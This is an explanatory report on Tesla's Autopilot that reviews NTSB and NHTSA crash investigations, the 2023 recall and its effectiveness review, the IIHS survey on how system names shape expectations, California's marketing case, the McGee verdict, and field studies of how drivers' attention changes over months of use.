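On 1 March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The truck was crossing the road at about 11 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The impact again sheared off the car's roof, and the 50-year-old driver died.

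After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation, but it criticized Tesla more strongly than before. In the Williston report, it had said that Autopilot's design contributed to the driver's overreliance. It now said that the design contributed to the crash itself, as did Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. Good Morning America reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had already said after Williston that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention".

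In March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane near a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, sped up to about 71 mph and hit a concrete barrier, killing the driver. His hands had been on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but the car did not detect them in the last six. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

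This driver had reportedly complained about Autopilot before the crash. If so, he relied on it even though he had reason to doubt it.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to suitable conditions and find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged. By February 2020, it had classified Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

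### What 956 crashes had in common

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in 2021, after several Teslas had crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. In June 2022 it expanded the inquiry into an engineering analysis, EA22002, which it closed in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them into the categories below, where "FSD Beta" refers to an early test version of Full Self-Driving.

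| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
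| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside about half of the crashes and based its findings on the 467 in the top three rows. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators had data recorders, logs and video from the cars, but for the 510 crashes in the following year they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for only some. The agency drew similar conclusions from both sets.

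All 13 fatal crashes in those top three rows were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. To learn whether an attentive driver could have responded, the agency measured how long the hazard would have been visible to such a driver, which it could do for 109 of the 143 frontal crashes it studied in detail. The table adds how far a car travels in that time at 65 mph.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance covered at 65 mph |
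|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 291 metres or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 145 to 291 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 58 to 145 metres |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 58 metres |

The hazard was therefore in view for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 metres in five seconds. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a driver needs about 104 metres to stop, so one who responded at once to a stationary obstacle would stop about 40 metres short of it.

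With only two seconds, the same driver would brake for half a second and hit the obstacle at about 57 mph. The crash would still be severe, but the car would hit with about a quarter less energy than without braking. NHTSA says that in the fastest crashes, an attentive driver might have reduced the damage but could not have prevented the crash.

These calculations assume a dry road and a hazard that is obvious as soon as it appears. Some hazards were probably like the Williston truck, which was visible for a while before anyone could have known it would get in the way. That delay matters most in crashes where the hazard was visible for about five seconds, and is much less likely to excuse a driver who had more than ten.

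NHTSA could establish what the driver had done in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78 per cent, the driver either did not steer or steered less than a second before the crash.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled Williston. In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. In March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. Both the bus and the child would have been visible.

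Braking and steering records cannot show whether all these drivers were looking away. The five drivers who hit the rubbish bag in Volvo's second experiment had their eyes on the road, yet their records would show the same late or missing response as those of someone reading a message. NHTSA concluded that the drivers in the crashes it investigated "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task", which could describe either kind of driver.

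NHTSA noted that these drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for driver engagement at the time. The Williston driver had also met them.

These results also weaken one of NHTSA's stated reasons for closing its first inquiry. In 2017 the agency said that most of the crashes it reviewed left the car and driver less than three seconds to react, and it treated the long lapse at Williston as unusual. Those crashes included some in which another vehicle struck the Tesla, so the two sets differ. But when investigators looked specifically at Teslas that ran into something, long warning times were common.

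### Switching off the steering by accident

The 111 crashes in the third row happened differently. If the driver turned the steering wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off and stayed off, but cruise control kept the car at its set speed. The car felt much as it had a moment earlier, but it no longer followed the lane.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which of a car's functions are switched on. For example, a driver resting a hand on the wheel while reaching for a drink might pull it hard enough to turn off the automated steering. The driver, thinking the car is still steering, sits back, and the car begins to drift.

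Drivers have very little time to notice that Autosteer has switched off. Of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after it did. At 65 mph, a car pointing just one degree away from the line of its lane moves sideways by half a metre every second. A Model Y in the middle of a standard 12-foot American lane has about 0.9 metres on each side, so it would reach the lane marking in less than two seconds.

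Tesla gave drivers some indication of whether Autosteer was on. A steering-wheel symbol on the display was blue while Autosteer was on and grey when it was available but off. NHTSA's 2017 report also describes an alarm that told drivers to take over if the car crossed a lane line within 40 seconds of an override and could not detect their hands on the wheel. A driver who had just overridden Autosteer by leaning on the wheel might still have a hand there, so the alarm might not sound. Even if it did, the car would already be leaving its lane.

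NHTSA had also looked for this problem in 2017. It found a few cases of mode confusion but considered them isolated events with different causes, and it saw no sign of a design defect. That review covered only crashes in which an airbag had deployed during the first months that Autopilot was on sale. The later review covered more than five years and drew on far more crashes.

The force on a steering wheel doesn't show what the driver believed, and NHTSA says only that these drivers "may have" switched off Autosteer without realising it. It regards driver inattention, together with Autopilot's design, as the main contributor. That seems right, because mode confusion is dangerous mainly when the driver has also stopped watching the road. A driver who is watching will see the car drift and correct it, whatever the display shows.

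### How Autopilot compared with other makers' systems

NHTSA tested Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and found that when the driver steered, they briefly suspended lane-centring and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, so a driver who wanted to move slightly away from a passing truck had to overpower the system and then restart it. NHTSA argued that this can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

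The Delft experiment gives some support to that argument, because drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering continuously with the automation. But the other makers' systems, which suspend steering and then resume it, are closer to the traded control that produced slower reactions in the experiment. Copying them might have prevented many of the 111 override crashes, but it would not necessarily have made drivers respond faster to a truck across the road.

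NHTSA's broader criticism was that Tesla combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to engage, steered with a good deal of authority and worked on almost any road with lane markings. The agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for this combination, and also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed NHTSA's investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, in other words, over-trust. NHTSA had strong evidence of Autopilot's limits, since hundreds of cars hit things or left the road. It inferred drivers' expectations from Autopilot's design and the circumstances of the crashes, and did not report measuring them directly.

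The same criticism applies less well to the 145 crashes on slippery roads. The car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so even an attentive driver might not have prevented the crash. The mistake came earlier, when the driver used Autopilot in conditions Tesla did not recommend it for and the car allowed it.

### Only the crashes left a record

When Autopilot failed to react to a stopped van but the driver braked in time, there was usually nothing to report. NHTSA's files contain the cases in which supervision failed, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

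As a hypothetical example, suppose that cars on Autopilot meet 1,000 hazards that the system cannot handle. In 950 cases the driver is paying attention, and 10 of these end in a crash. In the other 50 the driver is not paying attention, and 40 of these end in a crash. An investigator who looks only at the 50 crashes will find an inattentive driver in 80 per cent of them, although drivers were inattentive in only 5 per cent of all 1,000 cases.

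If half of the drivers are inattentive, and 10 crashes again involve attentive drivers and 40 involve inattentive ones, the investigator receives the same files. NHTSA's figure of 82 per cent for late braking is compatible with either situation, so it can't be used to estimate how many Autopilot users neglect the road.

The files also cannot show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Drivers without any assistance also hit things in plain view. A fair comparison would need the distance driven with Autopilot on, and a matching count of crashes in similar cars on similar roads with it off. NHTSA chose not to base its case on a simple comparison of crash counts between Tesla and other carmakers, partly because Tesla does not learn of every crash involving Autopilot.

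NHTSA argued that a driver could satisfy Autopilot's checks while paying too little attention to avoid an obvious hazard, and that Tesla could have foreseen this. This part of its conclusion did not require a crash rate. The 59 crashes with at least five seconds of warning are good evidence for the first claim. Tesla had earlier said that its engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep, which supports the second.

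The death rate per mile matters in judging how serious the defect was. Fourteen deaths over more than five years would indicate a much higher risk if drivers had used Autopilot for a few million miles than if they had used it for billions. The files show that the safeguards could fail and how, but not how large the risk was.

### Tesla's position and the recall

Tesla has said repeatedly that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving. It is meant for a fully attentive driver who has hands on the wheel and is ready to take over, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. On this view, a driver who stops watching has misused the product and is responsible for what follows.

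Tesla's manual did say that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Each time a driver switched it on, the car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. The Williston driver received seven more warnings on his last trip. But Tesla also decided how the car would respond to a driver who ignored the instructions, and a company that knows some customers will ignore them is responsible for that decision too. At Williston, the car kept going at 74 mph even though it had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes.

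NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla several times in late 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall, number 23V838, for every model with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to add more warnings and alerts. It also conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", accepting that they might be too weak but still describing what the drivers did as misuse.

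Owners did not have to take their cars anywhere, since Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update. The recall report, which Teslarati quotes, lists several changes:

- more prominent visual alerts
- a simpler way of switching Autosteer on and off
- additional checks when a driver switches Autosteer on, uses it away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls such as signals
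- suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention

Tesla said the suspension would last a week, Carrier Management (2024) reported. It takes effect after the car has forced Autopilot off three or five times because the driver was not attentive enough, according to IoT World Today.

The update did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like US-27A. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* explains that Tesla instead added warnings on roads with intersections. The NTSB had asked for a restriction six years earlier. A warning leaves the decision to the driver, who may have used Autopilot on the same road for months without trouble and has little reason to expect any this time.

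By the end of January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure is high because Tesla can send out updates easily, and it doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

### Whether the recall worked

On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a new case, RQ24009, to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three reasons besides the agency's own preliminary tests. Cars with the new software had crashed. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

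The update included an optional setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. Previously, drivers had to pull it twice to get both cruise control and steering. A single pull leaves less room for confusion about what is on, but IoT World Today reported that the setting was not the default on cars that received the update. Drivers who do not know they are prone to mode confusion are unlikely to look for the setting.

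In its May 2024 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that its technicians had covered the camera that watches the driver and compared cars with the old and new software. They found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that a driver could avoid any improvement that depended on the camera by blocking it, although it does not rule out that the update had an effect when the camera had a clear view.

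The letter also lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions (45%), six involved a loss of grip (30%) and five followed an accidental override (25%). The shares among the 467 earlier crashes were almost the same, at 45%, 31% and 24%. So there is no sign that the update dealt with one type of crash better than the others, though with only 20 cases a real change in the mix could easily go unnoticed.

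The total is even harder to interpret. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. It counted 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, which would be about a quarter of that rate. But cars received the update at different times, NHTSA counted only those that had it when they crashed, and its list was preliminary. The apparent improvement could largely result from how and when the agency counted.

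To settle the matter, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that outsiders do not have, including the number of warnings and suspensions and the distance driven since the update. It also asked how Tesla had used the science of human behaviour to design Autopilot and test the fix. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the agency wanted to know every job involved in that work, the qualifications of the people doing it and whether the positions still existed. These questions were sensible because the remedy consisted largely of warnings, whose value depends on how people respond to them.

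Tesla's answers are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, so the agency has no version it can release. Tesla later asked for more time on some of the remaining questions, and NHTSA agreed in August 2024 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024).

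NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the case. Tesla no longer offers Autopilot on new cars, but the case still affects the two million older cars covered by the recall.

Fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems have continued. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three in which federal filings reported one of the systems as engaged. The public records are redacted and do not make clear whether it was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, so outsiders cannot tell whether these deaths are evidence that the recall's remedy is inadequate.

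## What the name Autopilot leads people to expect

NHTSA inferred what drivers expected of Autopilot from how they crashed. More direct evidence comes from a survey that asked drivers what they would consider safe, and from a man whose car killed someone and who explained in court what he had thought it would do. Both bear on whether Tesla's wording has led people to trust the car too much.

### Trust before the first drive

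Someone collecting a new Tesla knows little besides its purpose, which is one of Lee and See's three bases for trust (performance, process and purpose). Their idea of that purpose comes from the name, the advertising and what they have heard Elon Musk say. Musk has claimed for more than ten years that a Tesla can drive itself as safely as a human, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026). Tesla also announced in October 2016 that every car it was building would have the hardware for full self-driving. Plaintiffs in a later crash case cite this promise in their *Original Complaint for Damages for Personal Injury and Wrongful Death* (2022).

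Tesla sells directly to the public, so its website matters more than a traditional carmaker's. Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which a federal court found that the website's Autopilot page was typically buyers' only written source of detailed marketing information. The court inferred that the buyers had probably seen the page and let many of them sue as a group. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision because nobody had proved that all the buyers saw the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. Researchers have the same difficulty establishing who has seen Musk's claims, which can raise expectations only among people who come across them.

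Experience can correct a false first impression only in situations the driver has let the car handle. Suppose the name Autopilot has made one new owner 90 per cent sure that the car would stop for a vehicle parked beyond the end of a road, while another, who has read the manual, is 30 per cent sure. Both always brake for such junctions themselves, so neither learns whether the car would have stopped, and after a year they should still be 90 and 30 per cent sure. In practice both may become more confident, because the car's good driving elsewhere improves their overall opinion of it.

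### Five names and no manufacturers

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, ran a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers to find out how much the names of Level 2 systems affect people's beliefs (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver which activities would be safe while a system was operating, for two systems chosen at random from Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. According to InsideEVs, the interviewers gave the systems' names but not their makers.

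Forty-eight per cent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist, the next highest, and 27 per cent for Cadillac's Super Cruise. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that more people also approved of texting, reading a book, talking on a phone or looking at the scenery with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six per cent thought napping would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

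The 2,005 drivers each gave two answers, spread over five systems, so there were about 800 answers per system. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist is very likely real. The 6 per cent figure for napping with Autopilot is weaker evidence because it represents only about 48 people, some of whom may have misheard the question or been joking. If such mistakes and jokes largely account for the 3 per cent for the other systems, only about half of the 6 per cent reflects anything particular to Autopilot.

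People's answers did not match what the systems allowed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, as Digital Trends pointed out, yet fewer people approved of doing so with Super Cruise than with Autopilot. Tesla described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature" in its manual, but the president of IIHS said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal that this message "clearly hasn't reached everybody".

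IIHS assigned the names at random, so the people asked about Autopilot should have been much like those asked about the other systems. The difference in their answers therefore came from the names, but not necessarily from their literal meaning. Autopilot had been in the news for years, and many people would have connected it with Tesla even though the interviewer did not mention the company. Some of the 48 per cent may have been thinking of Musk's promises or a video of a car steering itself. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would have to describe one imaginary system to everybody and change only its name.

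Volvo's test-track experiments come closer to isolating the effect of how a car is described, although they did not involve Tesla. More than a quarter of the drivers who had attended a class on the car's limits still hit the obstacle, so people can over-trust a car that has no misleading name, even after hearing an accurate description of its limits.

### What people tell an interviewer and what they do

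Tesla objected that the IIHS survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. This is fair, since IIHS sampled drivers in general, most of whom had presumably never used Autopilot. Owners see a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel every time the automatic steering comes on, which could correct a mistaken belief on the first day. The survey is a better guide to the views of people who form an opinion before seeing that reminder, such as someone deciding whether to buy the car or lend it to a teenager.

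The questions also measured what people considered safe, which is one step in the chain from belief to behaviour that Lee and See described. A person who approves of driving hands-free may still watch the road closely, and one who tells the interviewer that texting is dangerous may still answer a message at 70 mph. In the simulator study by Tang and colleagues, drivers' general trust in automation did not reliably predict how they monitored it. A telephone answer about a system the person has never used seems likely to be an even weaker guide.

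A stronger study would record what buyers expect of the car before they collect it, then film them driving it for several months. It could show whether the people with the highest expectations look away from the road most, or whether everyone ends up with similar habits.

### NHTSA's argument and Tesla's answers

NHTSA argued in 2024 that the term Autopilot evokes "the idea of drivers not being in control" and may "invite drivers to overly trust the automation". It said other manufacturers generally use the words "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the system work together.

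The survey supports the first part of this argument better than the second. The name Autopilot raised expectations more than the other names did, but more people approved of driving hands-free with ProPilot Assist than with Super Cruise, even though only the former has "Assist" in its name. People may have paid more attention to "Pilot" than to "Assist". Adding a modest word to an ambitious name might change expectations less than NHTSA would hope.

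Tesla has defended the name by comparing it with an aircraft's autopilot, which also works under human supervision. The comparison is accurate, and a pilot would probably understand it, but the name can mislead car buyers who think an aircraft's autopilot flies the plane by itself. Pilots are also trained to work with automation, unlike most car owners.

Tesla's other main answer is that it repeatedly tells people the truth. In a February 2026 court filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company wrote that nobody could buy or use these features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Such statements make it hard for owners to claim they never heard of the limits, but they leave out details that drivers need. Someone can know the car is not autonomous and still believe it will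 brake for a parked SUV, since many ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking do that in some circumstances.

Tesla's current name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a similar weakness. A driver who reads "Supervised" learns that somebody must watch, but not where the car is likely to fail, and "Full Self-Driving" still suggests there will be little to correct. Reminding drivers of their responsibility may not be enough either, since those in the Delft experiment could feel responsible and still react late.

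### California's case against the advertising

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, took Tesla to an administrative court over its wording. In the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), officials objected to four things, which they had found mainly on Tesla's website:

- the label "Autopilot"
- the label "Full Self-Driving Capability"
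- a sentence describing a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat"
- a passage about a car that would check the owner's calendar, drive to the appointment and park itself

Officials alleged that these statements presented the cars as autonomous when they were not. Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features available at the time required active supervision. The DMV replied that the disclaimer contradicted the original claims and so did not remedy the violation.

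WardsAuto reported that Tesla argued "self-driving" was aspirational and that the state had implicitly approved the names by allowing them for years. Tesla also claimed that an order to drop the names would infringe its right to free speech. Only the argument that "self-driving" was aspirational concerns what a customer would understand. It is somewhat persuasive for the calendar passage, which was partly in the future tense. It is less persuasive for the sentence about trips without any action by the driver, because "is designed to" could describe either the car on sale or one that Tesla hoped to build.

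After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled that the terms were misleading and unlawful. She found that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

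Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case. It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and on 17 February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend either licence, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). That same month, Tesla sued the DMV to reverse the order and regain the right to use both old terms, calling the decision factually wrong and legally flawed. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026.

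The DMV accused Tesla of making untrue or misleading statements. It argued that these statements encouraged dangerous over-reliance, but its accusation did not identify a driver who had relied on them or a crash they had caused. The ruling is therefore about Tesla's wording, and it includes no estimate of how many drivers misunderstood that wording or drove differently because of it.

### What George McGee thought his car would do

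On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder beyond. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

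McGee told police at the scene that he had looked down and run the stop sign, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) quotes his later testimony that he thought the car would help if he missed something or made a mistake, and that he had become "too comfortable" with it as he "continued to have good, successful drives".

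By the driver's own account, experience strengthened his trust. He had driven that road home from work 30 or 40 times. If he had braked for the stop sign himself on those trips, he had learned nothing from them about whether the car could do it. In that case, his idea of the car as a helper that would catch his mistakes must have come from something else, perhaps its name, its marketing, or watching it slow for traffic.

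The name "Autopilot" is not obviously to blame in McGee's case. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lawyer criticised Tesla for choosing it when other makers used terms such as "driver assist" and "copilot" to discourage over-reliance, Michigan Public (2025) reported. But the plaintiffs' own expert, Missy Cummings, told Insurance Journal that McGee thought of the car as his copilot. A driver can reach for a phone because he believes a copilot is driving, so the milder word might not have prevented the crash.

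McGee accepted that he alone was responsible for watching the road and braking. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether he would have reached for the phone in any car other than a Tesla on Autopilot, he answered, "I don't believe so," according to Value the Markets' *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*. This suggests that a driver can understand his responsibility and still relax because he expects help. But McGee was speaking six years later about what he would have done in a different car, and he had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that shared the blame.

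### What the jury decided

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Its award against Tesla came to $242.6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). This included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

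The jurors had much more to consider than the name Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was attentive, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom let this claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation, which would have put Tesla's statements more directly at issue.

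Jurors nonetheless heard some of Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Tesla later complained that this was unfair, but Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, Electrek (2026) reported. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much those claims influenced the jurors, because even those who thought the name harmless could have held Tesla responsible for the missing camera or the warnings.

An American civil jury decides whether a company is liable to particular people, normally by judging what is more likely than not. The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of the responsibility, which the jury divided between the company and McGee. It does not mean that the name caused a third of the crash, or that a third of drivers misunderstand Autopilot. The IIHS survey can support a statement about drivers in general, because it sampled them at random and compared several names, but it cannot establish what McGee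 believed when he bent down. Jurors could hear both sides question him about that moment, but they could not observe how he would have acted if the system had a plainer name.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety.

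Business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that ordinary consumers knew they had to supervise Autopilot and would not have expected it to take back control from a driver who was accelerating.

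The IIHS survey gives some reason to doubt the first of those claims, since the year before the crash nearly half of drivers thought hands-free driving with Autopilot was safe. The survey isn't evidence about the second, because nobody asked drivers what the car would do while they pressed the accelerator. That was what McGee misunderstood, and neither the name nor a general warning to pay attention would have told him that pressing the pedal could cancel the help he was counting on.

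The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla argued its case again in November 2026, and the court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

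## How owners behave over months of use

George McGee testified that he grew too comfortable with Autopilot as one good drive followed another. Researchers have recorded people using Level 2 systems in everyday traffic for weeks or years to find out whether this happens to drivers in general. Several of these studies found that drivers took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road more when the automation was on. But one of the largest found no case of an Autopilot driver responding too late.

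### Fourteen newcomers with a borrowed Tesla

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave each of them a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to use for a month, after about an hour and a half of training. The cars ran software versions 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3, in which Autopilot monitored attention through the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the display flashed blue and showed a message to apply some. If the driver still did nothing, chimes sounded, and eventually the car slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

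Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that stopped at the silent flashing stage rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while alerts that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence, did other things in the gaps, and responded before the chimes began. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed how the car trains its driver, saying in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people will come to believe that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

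The drivers changed more than the number of alerts suggests. The sensor registered turning force rather than touch, so a driver with a hand resting on the wheel could still get an alert. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. Given the alert rates above, this means that alerts with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended than in the first week.

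The change in where they looked is less clear. Around the silent alerts, glances off the road rose by nine percentage points, but glances at the car's screen fell by eight, so the share of time spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. These people were new to the car as well as to Autopilot, and some may have stopped studying an unfamiliar display. They also spent nine percentage points more of their time on other activities, which included talking to passengers as well as phone use and eating.

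The researchers analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side, so they could not say how attention changed over a whole trip. They also lost about a third of the glance data to darkness, sunglasses and other problems. The drivers varied widely. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out, while ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out.

### Three groups of Volvo drivers

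IIHS and MIT also lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 commuters around Boston, for four weeks each, between November 2016 and May 2019. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared how much of the time these drivers handled a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects when driving by hand and when using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, on roads such as motorways.

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, in June 2017 and July 2018, though the researchers had not asked them to. Group A drove before the first update, group B between the two, and group C after the second.

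| Share of time busy with another task | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| By hand, weeks 3 and 4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1 and 2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3 and 4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 1 and 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

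Drivers in groups A and B seem to have been cautious at first and then relaxed, but the evidence is weak. Group B's 24.7 per cent represents roughly nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar tasks in about 36 minutes of driving by the whole group, so two drivers eating a meal could account for it. Group B's odds of doing something else rose by an estimated factor of more than four, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.2 to almost 16. For group A, the interval included no change.

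Both groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, which could have raised the averages even if no driver became more distracted. Suppose five drivers are busy with something else for 5 per cent of the time they use the system, and another five for 25 per cent. If they all drive equally far with it, the average is 15 per cent. If the first five then stop using it, the average rises to 25 per cent.

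Group C provides much more data, almost 26 hours on Pilot Assist, and shows no clear change between the two halves of the month. Even in the first half, its drivers did other things for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove by hand. They may still have grown less cautious with experience, but too early for a comparison of fortnights to detect. At their rate of use, they would have passed group A's total for the entire month in about two days. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that heavy use in conditions where the system performs well may bring on distraction sooner.

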